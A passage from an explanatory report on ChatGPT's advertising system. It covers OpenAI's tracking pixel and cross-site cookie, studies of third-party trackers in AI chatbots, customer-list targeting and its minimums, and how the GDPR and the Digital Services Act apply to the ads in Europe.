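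According to OpenAI's help page, AAM detects information that customers enter into forms. Buchodi found that the pixel also read text on the page and the data that websites pass to their other marketing tools. The data passed to those tools was the largest source of email addresses. The pixel collected identifying details by itself in 685 cases, and advertisers deliberately supplied them in 255. Its list of things not to collect included passwords, card numbers and diagnoses.

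The address of a page can still reveal something sensitive. OpenAI says in its documentation that the pixel adds the page's "origin", which normally means only the website's name. Buchodi found that the pixel also sent the rest of the address, apart from anything after a question mark. Some addresses named a medical condition or led to forms for people seeking help with debts or a lawsuit. OpenAI keeps ads out of conversations about a user's own illness, but it can learn from an advertiser's pixel that someone has visited a page about that illness.

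### A cookie tied to the ChatGPT account

The click code identifies one click, and the browser reference works on one advertiser's site. Buchodi also found a cookie, called __obi, that works across sites. When someone uses ChatGPT in a browser, OpenAI can create a random identifier, link it to the account and store it in this cookie for a year. If the person later visits a shop that uses OpenAI's pixel, the browser sends the cookie back to OpenAI.

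Twelve commercial websites, including Wayfair, HelloFresh and Coursera, sent OpenAI the same identifier from Buchodi's phone. Logged-out users also got identifiers, linked to their device instead of an account.

This shows that OpenAI has what it needs to connect visits on different sites to a ChatGPT account, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI does so. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Could Be Tracked Across Websites Through OpenAI's New Ad Cookie* (2026) noted that nobody had observed the final match, which would happen on OpenAI's servers.

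Not every ChatGPT user gets the cookie. In Buchodi's tests of Chrome on Android, only about one ChatGPT session in five set the cookie. Safari and all iPhone browsers block this kind of cookie. Chrome on computers remains untested.

Shops can ask visitors for consent before measuring their purchases, but OpenAI's consent setting doesn't fully control this cookie. Schipper (2026) explains in *You installed OpenAI's tracker yourself* that the browser sends the cookie when it downloads the pixel's code, before the code can check whether the visitor agreed. OpenAI promises only that the pixel won't report events without consent. To stop the cookie as well, the shop has to wait for consent before loading the pixel.

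OpenAI's cookie policy lists __obi as an analytics cookie, a category the company describes as helping it understand how people use its services. A user who accepts analytics cookies but refuses marketing ones can therefore still get it. When Buchodi asked why __obi was classified this way, OpenAI's support team said it would pass on the observations but didn't answer the question.

### Does turning off personalization stop this?

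Turning off "Personalize ads" doesn't appear to stop advertisers from sending data to OpenAI. The setting is in ChatGPT, while the pixel runs on the advertiser's website and the Conversions API runs on the advertiser's server. OpenAI's documentation for these tools doesn't mention any ChatGPT setting that would block the data or make OpenAI discard it.

OpenAI says it doesn't currently use data from the pixel or the Conversions API for "user-level personalization". So if the potluck host buys an enchilada kit, OpenAI shouldn't use that purchase to choose the host's next ad. The company hasn't ruled out doing so later, and has already built an opt-out for it. But the advertiser controls the opt-out, which is off by default. OpenAI doesn't say whether a user's own "Personalize ads" setting would also apply.

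OpenAI can use the sale to improve its ad system even if the host has turned personalization off. It said in May that data from advertisers would help it show more relevant ads and match them better. For example, it might learn from the host's purchase that people who plan parties without an oven tend to buy kits, and then show the ad to other people in similar conversations.

Users can limit data collection in their browsers by refusing analytics cookies where ChatGPT offers the choice, or by using a browser that blocks cookies from other sites. An ad blocker may also stop the pixel. A shop's server can still report a sale through the Conversions API, which OpenAI promotes as a way to avoid relying on the browser alone.

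### What a click reveals

Like the law firm with its page about divorce, other advertisers can guess from a click what a visitor has been discussing. Suppose a self-storage company runs one ad for people renovating a house and another for people planning to move abroad, each linking to a different page on its site. If someone arrives through the second ad and rents a unit, the company knows the customer's name and can guess that they are leaving the country.

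How good the guess is depends on how closely OpenAI matched the ad to the topic. The numbers here are invented:

| Conversations that showed the ad | Number | Share who clicked | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| About moving abroad | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |
| About something else | 5,000 | 0.8% | 40 |

Of the 240 people who clicked, 200 (83 per cent) had been discussing a move abroad. If the other 40 are just as likely to rent a unit, and 24 people rent one in total, a company that assumes all 24 are moving abroad will be right about 20 named customers and wrong about four. If only 5 per cent of its other customers are moving abroad, the company has learned a lot from the ad.

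Looser matching makes the guess less accurate. If the ad appears in 20,000 unrelated conversations instead of 5,000, it gets 160 clicks from them, and only 56 per cent of the people who click have been discussing a move. Advertisers can't easily tell how loose the matching is, because OpenAI doesn't report which prompts led to an ad.

An advertiser can guess the topic of a chat correctly and still be wrong about the customer, who may have been asking about a move on behalf of a daughter, or considering one they later decided against. If personalization is on, the ad may reflect an older chat. The advertiser learns only the general subject, so it won't know whether the customer told ChatGPT they were moving because of a new job or a divorce.

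An advertiser often learns as much from a person's visit as from the ad that led to it. Someone who books an international removal firm is obviously moving abroad, however they found it. The click tells the advertiser more when the product is ordinary and the ad's audience is narrow, as with the storage unit. Search advertisers can make similar guesses from the keywords they bid on, but context hints can describe narrower audiences.

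The storage company may not have broken OpenAI's rule against using reports to identify people, because its own server recorded the visit and the customer supplied the name. A user who doesn't want to reveal the connection can open the company's website directly instead of clicking the ad.

### Trackers in nine chatbots

OpenAI's pixel runs on advertisers' websites. Chatbots' own websites and apps can also contain other companies' tracking code, which might reveal parts of a conversation even if the user never clicks an ad. In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) looked for such code in nine services: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Le Chat and Meta AI. Most of the researchers work at IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid.

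The researchers ran the tests in Spain in May 2026, according to *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026). They posed as someone with a medical condition, asked the chatbots about health, and recorded what their browsers and an Android phone sent to other companies. They repeated this with different cookie choices, with free and paid accounts, and with and without sharing the conversation. They analyzed each combination only once, because trial runs had given the same results every time.

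Every service contacted at least one advertising or tracking company. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps also passed on something from the conversation, such as its link, its title, a prompt or a screenshot. In the worst case, Grok sent a screenshot and the latest prompt to Google, Meta and TikTok when a user shared a chat, according to Zahn in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok*.

The finding for ChatGPT was much milder. KIberblick reported that ChatGPT's website sent the conversation's ID to Datadog, whose software monitors how well websites work. Zahn lists ChatGPT among five services that passed on links to chats. The two accounts may describe the same thing, since the ID is enough to reconstruct the link. Neither reports that ChatGPT sent prompts or screenshots, and Zahn names only Grok, Gemini and Le Chat as passing on titles.

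In preliminary results published in early May, the team reported that ChatGPT's website sent both the link and the title of a chat to Google Analytics when a user was logged in to a free account. The title is missing from the later reports, and it isn't clear why. OpenAI may have changed its website, or the result may have depended on the test conditions.

Titles matter more than links for ChatGPT. A title can reveal that someone asked about a diagnosis, but an ordinary conversation link opens only for its owner, though anyone with the link to a shared chat can read it. In *LeakyLM*, ndurner criticized the preliminary report as more dramatic than its evidence and pointed out that leaked links could expose a conversation's content only on Grok and in some cases on Perplexity. The researchers had no evidence that any tracking company had read users' conversations.

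After the researchers rejected all optional cookies, 80.8 per cent of the third-party services remained active, according to Rijo. That is probably 21 of the 26 advertising and tracking services that the team found on the chatbots' websites. The figure covers all nine chatbots together, so the share for ChatGPT alone may differ. It also doesn't measure how much data the services received. The researchers found no consistent difference between free and paid accounts.

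The study contains little about ChatGPT's ads, which didn't reach Spain until late August. OpenAI's promise to keep conversations private from advertisers doesn't cover a monitoring company like Datadog. On 15 August, OpenAI added a notice about third-party trackers to its privacy policy. The researchers don't say whether their work prompted the addition.

Such leaks can be accidental. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a separate study of chatbot websites, found that many happened because ordinary tracking code collects the title of the page it runs on. On a chatbot's website, that title may be a summary of the conversation.

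Temporary chats seem to protect users better than refusing cookies does. *Tracking Conversations*, a study of 20 chatbots, found that 17 shared data with other companies during normal chats. Ten had a private or temporary mode, and the study found no case in which that mode exposed the conversation's content or the user's identity.

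## Targeting people by email address and phone number

Advertisers can upload a list of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs for people they want to reach or avoid. OpenAI looks for the ChatGPT users on the list and calls this group a custom audience.

### From a customer list to an audience

Suppose a furniture chain has the email addresses of 100,000 past customers. According to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, the chain can upload a file of these addresses to Ads Manager, either as plain text ("raw") or hashed. It can add phone numbers in either form, and Android advertising IDs unhashed.

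The software then tidies the raw entries, for example by changing capital letters to lowercase, and matches them to OpenAI users. It removes duplicates, invalid entries and people without a match. The process usually takes 20 to 30 minutes. The chain then sees an approximate number of matched users, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI adds custom-audience targeting to ChatGPT Ads with minimum of 25,000 users* (2026). OpenAI doesn't show the chain who they are.

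The chain can use the audience in three ways:

- **Include:** only people in the audience can see the ads.
- **Exclude:** people in the audience can't see the ads. The chain might do this to avoid advertising sofas to people who have just bought one.
- **Adjust bids:** the chain multiplies its maximum bid by anything from 0.1 to 10 for people in the audience. Other people can still see the ads.

A bid adjustment can change which ad wins an auction. In the earlier potluck auction, the grocery delivery ad lost because its expected revenue was $25 and the meal kit ad's was $30. If the grocery service doubles its bid for past customers, its expected revenue for them rises to $50, and it wins. Two people could type the same words into ChatGPT and see different ads because one of them once gave a shop an email address.

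### What hashing hides

As with the pixel's data, hashing a list doesn't hide customers whose addresses OpenAI already has. If Ana bought a lamp from the furniture chain with the email address she uses for ChatGPT, OpenAI can find the matching code among its own accounts and learn that she is on the chain's list, which is all it would have learned from the raw address.

Hashing protects Ben more, who also bought a lamp but has never used ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't already have his address to compare with the code it receives, and it can't easily turn that code back into an address. If the chain uploads the raw list instead, OpenAI receives Ben's email address too.

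### How the rules changed

Juozas Kaziukenas, an entrepreneur, posted screenshots of the tool on 14 May, when only some advertisers had it, according to PPC Land. More advertisers gained access in early July. *Custom Audiences Come to ChatGPT Ads*, a post on Jon Loomer's advertising blog, described a test in which OpenAI found no matches for the blog's list and marked it "too small". A note in Ads Manager gave a minimum of 100,000 identifiers, but it was unclear whether that meant uploaded entries or matched users.

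Later that month, OpenAI listed a different minimum on its help page, requiring an audience to have at least 25,000 matched users before an advertiser could use it for any of the three purposes. OpenAI still recommends at least 100,000 users for including people or adjusting bids.

In the week of 31 August, OpenAI removed the minimum list size for exclusions and began accepting Android advertising IDs, according to PPC Land (2026). A shop with 3,000 recent buyers could now exclude them from its ads. PPC Land's explanation for treating inclusion lists differently is that a small one concentrates ads on a few identifiable people, while a small exclusion list only removes those people from a much larger group.

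OpenAI may also be making customer lists easier to use. *LiveRamp Expands OpenAI Deal With First-Party Data Targeting* (Osmundson, 2026) cited a report by The Information that LiveRamp, which already helped advertisers measure their ChatGPT ads, was extending its partnership with OpenAI to customer targeting.

### 404 Media's two ads

The tool attracted wider attention in October, after 404 Media bought two identically worded ads warning that "ChatGPT isn't private". *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts, Phone Number* (Cox, 2026) reported that the outlet wanted to learn how the targeting worked. The ads linked to the outlet's article on Project Lily, and their context hints covered people asking about privacy or "current technology and AI topics".

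Ads Manager also gave 404 Media the option to upload a list. Cox wrote that the advertiser could be a big business or "essentially a random person". *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email* (Cox, 2026), a newsletter published the same day, put the time required at five minutes. But 404 Media didn't use anyone's personal data in its test. Its ads therefore show that a small news outlet could target ads by topic, while the evidence for targeting by list comes from the options in Ads Manager, OpenAI's documentation and the company's replies to Cox. A random person could open the tool in five minutes but would struggle to assemble a list large enough to target ads.

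OpenAI told Cox that it deletes uploaded files after processing them, usually within 24 hours. It also said that advertisers can't see which individuals matched or pick out specific people, and that being on a list "does not, by itself, cause an ad to be shown".

The deletion covers only the uploaded file, not the audience OpenAI makes from it. Advertisers can add or remove members later without starting again, so OpenAI must keep some record of who belongs to each audience.

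Cox also asked whether OpenAI hashes raw addresses and phone numbers when an advertiser uploads them, as Meta does. OpenAI didn't answer, and repeated that advertisers could upload either kind. Dellinger (2026), in the Gizmodo article *Here's How ChatGPT Is Targeting You With Ads*, worried that raw data could in theory be exposed. Deletion within a day would limit that risk. The answer matters most for people like Ben, who don't use ChatGPT. If the advertiser's browser hashed the list before sending it, OpenAI would never receive their plain addresses. Hashing after the file arrived would protect them less.

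### Does the floor prevent narrow targeting?

In February, before it offered custom audiences, OpenAI promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting" but didn't define "narrow". The 25,000 minimum is the most concrete guardrail it has published since.

Cox described the floor as 25,000 entries on the uploaded list, and Dellinger repeated that. According to OpenAI's help page and its statement to Cox, the floor counts matched users. The difference can be large, because many entries won't match:

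| Share of entries that match | Entries needed to reach 25,000 matched users |
|---|---|
| 20% | 125,000 |
| 40% | 62,500 |
| 60% | About 41,700 |

If 20 per cent of the furniture chain's 100,000 addresses match, it can only exclude those 20,000 users, but if 40 per cent match, it has 40,000 and can use the list in all three ways. OpenAI hasn't published typical match rates. Craig Graham, a marketing consultant who tried the tool in July, cautioned that lists matched only partially, according to PPC Land. The post on Loomer's blog predicted low rates, because fewer people have a ChatGPT account than a Facebook account and many sign up with a different address from the one they give to shops.

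OpenAI also requires at least 25,000 matched users to remain after an advertiser excludes people. Otherwise, an advertiser could get around the minimum by including 25,001 people and excluding 25,000 of them to target one person.

It doesn't mention a similar check for location or topic. Since 22 May, US advertisers have been able to target individual ZIP codes, according to PPC Land. Suppose the chain has 40,000 matched users, 80 of them in one ZIP code, and five of those 80 ask ChatGPT about moving house this month. The chain could use OpenAI's tools to include its list, select that ZIP code and write context hints about moving.

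The minimum may apply only to the lists, in which case the chain could run this campaign for a handful of people. OpenAI's wording favors this reading, since it requires the minimum to be met after exclusions and mentions no other filter. Alternatively, the minimum may be one of several safeguards, and OpenAI may block very small campaigns in some way it hasn't described. Nothing in its published rules confirms this, but advertising companies don't always disclose such checks.

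Topic is also a weaker filter than location, because context hints don't guarantee a match. Some of the other 75 people in the ZIP code might see the ad while asking about something else, so an advertiser can't count on reaching exactly five people. But even 80 people is far fewer than 25,000.

OpenAI also doesn't state whether the number of matched users includes people on Plus and other plans without ads. If it does, an audience of 25,000 could contain far fewer people who can see an ad.

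The minimum list size stops advertisers from uploading a single email address and aiming ads at its owner, so OpenAI keeps its promise in that sense. But if "narrow" refers to the number of people a campaign finally reaches, OpenAI hasn't published a rule that fulfills the promise.

### Standard practice, with conversations added

Zach Edwards's phrase "boiling the frog" describes a change so gradual that people don't notice it, and Edwards thought most other large companies did the same. Cox also called the practice "somewhat standard" across the industry. PPC Land named Google's Customer Match and Meta's Custom Audiences as direct precedents. Loomer's blog called OpenAI's version "incredibly basic" and compared it to what Facebook had offered more than a decade earlier.

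The timeline fits Edwards's description of a gradual change. Advertisers couldn't upload lists in February, but by September they could use email addresses, phone numbers and Android phone IDs. This doesn't establish that OpenAI was hoping nobody would notice, since companies often release features in stages and OpenAI published its rules for advertisers.

OpenAI has told users much less. Its help page for users lists the information about them that can influence ads, but the list doesn't include email addresses or phone numbers that advertisers upload. The closest reference, elsewhere on the page, is to advertisers' "targeting selections". A user would have to read the instructions for advertisers to learn that these can include uploaded contact details.

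Matching ads to conversations makes this familiar practice more revealing. Suppose a phone company uploads its customer list and writes context hints about people who want to leave their provider. A customer who spends several messages complaining to ChatGPT about a bill might then see a discount from that company. On a social network, the company could show the discount to all its customers, but most of them wouldn't be thinking of leaving. Google comes closer by letting advertisers combine customer lists with search keywords, but the customer would have to search for something like "cancel phone contract". ChatGPT's ad system can infer that a customer wants to leave even if they never use those words.

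The customer might welcome the discount. But as with the storage company's ads, a click can reveal what the chat was about. Once the customer logs in, the phone company knows they were probably about to leave, and it could use that when deciding whether to offer them a better price next year.

Using the click this way might break the company's contract with OpenAI. OpenAI's terms for ad tools forbid advertisers to use the audience tools, or data they collect in connection with them, to identify a ChatGPT user or to "infer sensitive or other information about any person". Read literally, this rule covers the guess about the phone customer. It is broader than the rule on reports discussed earlier, but just as hard to enforce.

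### What advertisers may not upload

Under OpenAI's terms, advertisers may upload only first-party data, which here means information they didn't buy, license or otherwise get from data brokers or other outside suppliers. They can pay another company to format, hash or match their lists, as long as that company doesn't add data from elsewhere. Advertisers must also have given any notice and obtained any consent the law requires.

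First-party data can also come from people who aren't customers. OpenAI's help page allows lists of "prospects", so a shop could presumably upload the email addresses of people who entered a prize draw but never bought anything, if it had the legal right to.

The terms prohibit data connected with services for children and data that could reveal someone's physical or mental health. They also prohibit other sensitive information, including data about:

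- sexual orientation, sex life, or being transgender or nonbinary
- race, ethnic origin, religion or philosophical beliefs
- political opinions, union membership or immigration status
- financial distress, disability or having been the victim of a crime
- genetic or biometric characteristics

A clinic therefore shouldn't upload its patients' addresses, and a debt adviser shouldn't upload its clients' addresses. In its data processing addendum, a contract about personal data, OpenAI (2026) also bans audience names that reveal anything of this kind.

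These rules are hard to enforce from the list alone. A cancer clinic's file of email addresses looks much like a furniture shop's, and a clinic that wanted to break the rules could name its audience "Spring newsletter". OpenAI can reject a list and knows which business uploaded it. Knowing the uploader would make a clinic easier to catch than a general retailer that had bought addresses from a broker. OpenAI hasn't published how often it checks lists or how many it has rejected.

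OpenAI's documents also limit what the company itself can do with the data, but these limits are less clear. Under the terms for ad tools, advertisers provide audience data for the "development, provision, and improvement" of OpenAI's products or services, which could cover almost anything. The addendum, which takes priority over those terms, is stricter about matching. When OpenAI checks whether people on a list are users, it acts as a data processor. This means it handles the personal data on the advertiser's behalf, and the advertiser remains responsible for it. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the result of a match, such as that Ana is a customer of the furniture chain, stays under the stricter rule after the matching is finished.

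### Can users opt out of matching?

OpenAI offers no setting that mentions advertisers' lists. The closest is "Personalize ads", whose description refers only to "your past chats, activity, and preferences", as quoted from Cox's article in Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026). Dellinger concluded that advertisers might still be able to target someone by an identifier after that person turned the setting off. OpenAI had not answered Gizmodo's request for more details about its targeting when Gizmodo published its article.

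However, OpenAI tells advertisers to avoid custom audiences in the EEA and Switzerland while ads personalization is unavailable there. This suggests that it considers list matching a form of personalization, in which case the switch might turn off both. But the advice might only be a precaution under European law.

A small experiment could help settle the question, because exclusion lists have no minimum size. A researcher could recruit 40 volunteers who see ads in ChatGPT, upload their email addresses with their consent, and exclude them from a campaign on an unusual topic. Half the volunteers would turn personalization off, and all would repeatedly ask ChatGPT about that topic. If only those with personalization off saw the ad, the setting would appear to block matching. If nobody saw it, the researcher would first need to check that the ad was reaching similar people who weren't on the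 list.

People can also opt out with the advertiser directly. OpenAI's addendum forbids advertisers to upload the data of anyone who has opted out, if honoring that choice means they must stop sharing it. But people have to know which companies hold their email address and contact each one. According to Bot Mutiny, Edwards has called for a law requiring advertisers that share sensitive personal information with companies like OpenAI to register as data brokers and give people a clear way to remove their data.

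Until then, methods outside the ad settings are more dependable. Shops can't match an email address that someone uses only for ChatGPT, although a phone number on the account or an Android advertising ID could still connect that person to a list. Android users can reset that ID. The Plus and Pro plans and the Ads-Free option remove all ads, whichever lists a person is on.

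## The European launch and consent for personalized ads

ChatGPT's ads reached 31 European countries on 24 August 2026, according to Digiday's *OpenAI’s ads business hits Europe at the six month mark*. They look the same as in the United States and appear on the same two plans. In the United States, OpenAI may use past chats to choose ads by default. In Europe, it uses the current chat and a few basic facts, and may use past chats only after the user agrees.

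Suppose a parent told ChatGPT about a new baby last month and now asks about used cars. In Boston, under the default settings, last month's chat can help select an ad for a family car, but in Lyon the baby can influence the ad only if it comes up again in the new chat.

| | User in the United States | User in the EEA |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Personalization generally on | Personalized ads not offered yet; OpenAI has to ask first |
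| What OpenAI uses | Current chat, past chats, memory, ad history, topics, basic facts such as location | Current chat, general location, language, device type, time of day |
| Customer lists | Advertisers can use them | OpenAI tells advertisers to avoid them for now |
| Refusing personalized ads | Turn off "Personalize ads" | Nothing to do now; later, decline when asked or withdraw consent |
| Refusing all ads | Ads-Free (Free plan only), Plus or Pro | The same |

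Personalized ads don't seem to have started in the EEA (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). In October, OpenAI still described them on its help page as "not initially available" there or in Switzerland, and it doesn't appear to have announced a start since. When they arrive, users will first be asked whether to opt in, according to Help Net Security.

Some coverage of the launch reads as if the European rule applied everywhere. Help Net Security, for example, wrote that ads came from the current topic, "not your past chats or memories", and its article doesn't mention Europe. An American reader could easily conclude that OpenAI ignores old chats, but the US default lets it use them.

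### The United Kingdom

OpenAI's help page excludes the EEA and Switzerland from personalized ads but not the United Kingdom, so British users may already be able to get them. They should have to agree first, because OpenAI's European privacy policy also covers the United Kingdom. A British user who finds "Personalize ads" on without having agreed to it would have good reason to complain.

OpenAI's explanation of the rules changed over the summer. According to Digiday's *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules*, OpenAI said in a 2 June update that it would serve ads only to users who explicitly opted in. Under the current policy, people who decline personalized ads still see other ads.

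The June policy also left advertising out of its table of legal grounds for using personal data, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads*. OpenAI confirmed on 11 August that ads had launched in the United Kingdom and posted a new policy on 14 August. British users therefore saw ads for at least a few days before the policy gave a legal ground for them.

### Consent and legitimate interest

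The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a company to have a legal ground for every use of personal data. The United Kingdom has kept its own version. OpenAI relies on two such grounds to choose ads.

Consent means that the person agrees beforehand. The choice has to be free, specific and informed, and the person has to express it through an action, such as clicking a button. A box the company has already ticked doesn't count. People can withdraw their consent at any time.

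Legitimate interest lets a company use a person's data without asking. The company must have a lawful aim and need the data to achieve it, and the person's own interests must not outweigh that aim. The person can object, but usually only after the company has started using the data.

The policy gives users three options, as Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, points out:

| Option | Data that OpenAI lists for choosing ads | Legal ground |
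|---|---|---|
| Personalized ads | Account details, chats (including past ones), ads viewed or clicked, other usage data, device information | Consent |
| "Generic" ads | Current chat, location, time of day, device type | Legitimate interest |
| Free with no ads, but lower limits | None | None given |

Consent also covers the use of information from advertisers to show more relevant ads. But OpenAI relies on legitimate interest to record which kinds of ads people view or click, which it does to report to advertisers and improve its ads. Declining personalized ads therefore limits how OpenAI picks ads for someone, but doesn't stop it from recording those views and clicks.

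### Why the current chat counts as personal data

Ads in ChatGPT don't fit Digiday's description of contextual ads as "served without reference to personal data", though a car ad in a motoring magazine does.

Under the GDPR, personal data is any information relating to a person who can be identified, and processing is almost anything a company does with it. A logged-in user's chat is personal data because it is attached to an account with an email address. OpenAI is therefore processing personal data when its software turns the potluck chat into search queries for ads, even though no employee reads the chat and the grocer never sees it. OpenAI's policy lists "Context of the current chat" as a type of personal data and gives a legal ground for using it.

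It is less clear whether legitimate interest is a sufficient ground. OpenAI says its interests are making AI accessible to everyone and helping advertisers reach people who might want their products. In OpenAI's favor, ChatGPT has to process the chat anyway to answer it, the ads are labeled, and advertisers don't receive the text. The weak point is necessity, because OpenAI could instead match ads to a broad subject such as "food" or show ads unrelated to the chat. Those ads would probably earn less, and a regulator would have to decide whether that makes the closer reading necessary.

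The argument is much weaker for sensitive conversations. The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, and a company can't use such data on the basis of legitimate interest alone. OpenAI's rule against ads near personal health conversations therefore also helps it comply with European law. If its software misses such a conversation and shows an ad based on it, OpenAI may have broken the GDPR as well as its own policy.

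European users can object to any processing that relies on legitimate interest. If the processing is for direct marketing, the company then has to stop. For other purposes, it can continue if it has compelling reasons. OpenAI doesn't explain which rule it applies to generic ads, or what a user would see after a successful objection. It might point the user to the free option without ads, but the user could reply that exercising a legal right shouldn't mean getting fewer messages.

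### Why OpenAI asks first

Meta had already tried the alternatives to consent. According to Digiday, it first argued that personalized ads were part of its contract with users, but regulators rejected this and fined it €390 million in January 2023. Meta then switched to legitimate interest. The EU's top court ruled on Meta's legal grounds that July, Norway banned the practice within weeks, and EU regulators extended the ban across the bloc in October, which left Meta with consent.

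OpenAI would have taken a large risk by personalizing European ads from past chats without asking users for consent. The decisions against Meta concerned behavioural advertising, so they don't settle whether OpenAI's generic ads are lawful. Generic ads draw on a single chat, which is a narrower source but can be very revealing.

Clara Westbrook, a privacy lawyer at Arbor Law, told Digiday that users who didn't want their data used for any ads might feel pressured to pay for a better plan. The free option without ads partly addresses this concern if OpenAI offers it in the user's country, but Go subscribers can't choose it.

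The choice between personalized and generic ads looks fairer, because declining personalization doesn't reduce the number of messages a user can send. The wording and layout of the consent prompt will matter a lot, since small changes to cookie notices have greatly affected how many people agree. In guidelines on how the GDPR and the EU's rules for online services fit together, the EDPB (2025), the board of European data protection authorities, explains when manipulative designs fall under the GDPR. Two of the main considerations are whether a company is processing personal data and whether the behaviour it is trying to influence relates to that processing. Both would seem to apply to a prompt that pushed people to accept personalized ads.

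### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is an EU law on how online services deal with illegal content, advertising and other risks. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August, a week after the ads arrived, the European Commission, the EU's executive, named ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

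OpenAI has four months from notification to meet the additional duties. The Commission gives the deadline as "by January 2027", and PPC Land gives it as the end of December. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gave the end of November, which doesn't fit a four-month period. The additional duties are therefore not yet due in early December 2026, though ChatGPT already had to follow the DSA's general rules for search engines.

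It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The European Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it answers questions partly by searching the web. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that the designation doesn't cover most conversations. A request to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a discussion of whom to vote for may not.

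In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. They also expect OpenAI to include its ad system in that assessment. This matters because many chats that carry ads, such as the one about the potluck, may involve no web search.

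The DSA applies only in the 27 EU countries. The GDPR also protects users in Norway, but neither law protects users in Switzerland or the United Kingdom, which have their own data protection laws.

### The bans on sensitive profiling and on profiling minors

Two of the DSA's advertising rules would become important once personalized ads begin. Article 26(3) bans ads based on profiling that uses special categories of data. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from their personal data, for example to predict their health or interests. Article 28(2) bans ads based on profiling that uses the user's personal data when the company knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor, as quoted in *DSA*, an article by the law firm Bird & Bird.

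The EDPB said in its guidelines that consent doesn't lift the ban on sensitive profiling, according to Pinsent Masons' *‘Rigid’ guidelines impact online platform advertising*. Suppose a user in Madrid discusses their diabetes with ChatGPT and later agrees to personalized ads. If Article 26(3) applies, OpenAI can't use that chat to profile the user and show them an ad for sugar-free snacks. If only the GDPR applies, the user's explicit consent might be enough.

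It is uncertain whether either ban applies to ChatGPT. Both apply to "providers of online platforms", but the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* shows this wording for Article 26(3). PPC Land lists both articles among the rules that matter to advertisers on the three newly designated services. That is right for Reddit and Roblox, which are platforms, but may not be for ChatGPT.

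The Commission's decision to label ChatGPT a search engine had an advantage. As Stan explains, the law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users upload. Calling ChatGPT a platform could have implied that its answers were someone else's content, and so given OpenAI similar protection. But the search engine label may exempt ChatGPT from two of the DSA's clearest limits on advertising.

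Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between Search and Platform* that ChatGPT is both a search engine and a platform, because it performs searches and also stores what users provide, including custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that users build for particular tasks. If the Commission or a court agreed, the two bans could apply. The article came out in January, before the designation, and the Commission has so far designated ChatGPT only as a search engine.

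Even generic ads might involve profiling, because one conversation can contain enough information for it. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* notes that a user may reveal their job, health concerns and political leanings in a single session. If the ad system inferred from such a session that the user was ill and chose an ad accordingly, that might be profiling, even without past chats.

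OpenAI's promise to show minors no ads goes further than Article 28(2), which bans only ads based on profiling. Both protections depend on OpenAI recognizing that a user is a minor.

### A public archive of ads

Article 39 of the DSA, which covers very large search engines, requires OpenAI to publish an archive of the ads it shows in the EU. According to PPC Land, each entry must include the ad's content, the advertiser, the dates it ran, the targeting criteria and the number of people it reached, and must stay available for a year after the ad last appeared.

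The archive could help outsiders check several of OpenAI's promises. Researchers could look for ads for banned products, such as gambling. They could also look for ads that reached only a few dozen people, which would help test OpenAI's promise to prevent narrow targeting. If OpenAI treats context hints as targeting criteria, the public could see that a law firm had aimed an ad at people considering divorce.

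The archive won't reveal which conversation led to an ad, so it can't show whether an ad appeared below a user's description of their own illness. Other DSA duties might help with this. OpenAI will have to undergo independent audits, and Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that approved researchers will be able to request data to study serious risks to the public.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the DSA. It fined the social network X €120 million in December 2025, partly over failures in its ad archive. But enforcement is slow. The shopping site Temu became a very large platform in May 2024 and received its first fine two years later.

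### What regulators and campaigners have done

No data protection authority appears to have announced an investigation or decision about ChatGPT's ads. Three days before the launch, Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026) said it was unclear how regulators would approach ads in chatbots.

Ireland will probably have the leading role in oversight. OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary is responsible for personal data in the EEA and Switzerland, which makes the Irish Data Protection Commission the lead authority under the GDPR, according to PPC Land. The European Commission supervises ChatGPT under the DSA together with Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator. For UK users, OpenAI names its San Francisco company as responsible for personal data, and complaints go to the Information Commissioner's Office.

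Campaign groups have also said little about the ads, and none appears to have filed a formal complaint. The day after the launch, Jan Penfrat (2026), a digital rights campaigner, quoted OpenAI's announcement on Mastodon with the hashtags #SurveillanceAds and #TrackingFreeAds, but made no legal argument.

Campaigners could follow the precedent of CDT's *Joint Statement against Xs Sensitive Ads Targeting* (2025), in which the digital rights organization and its allies argued that X broke Article 26(3) by using sensitive data to target ads. Anyone making a similar complaint about ChatGPT would first have to show that the article applies to it. The complaint would also be hard to bring before personalized ads begin, because OpenAI says it doesn't yet use Europeans' past chats to choose their ads.

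## Zoë Hitzig's resignation and the argument about incentives

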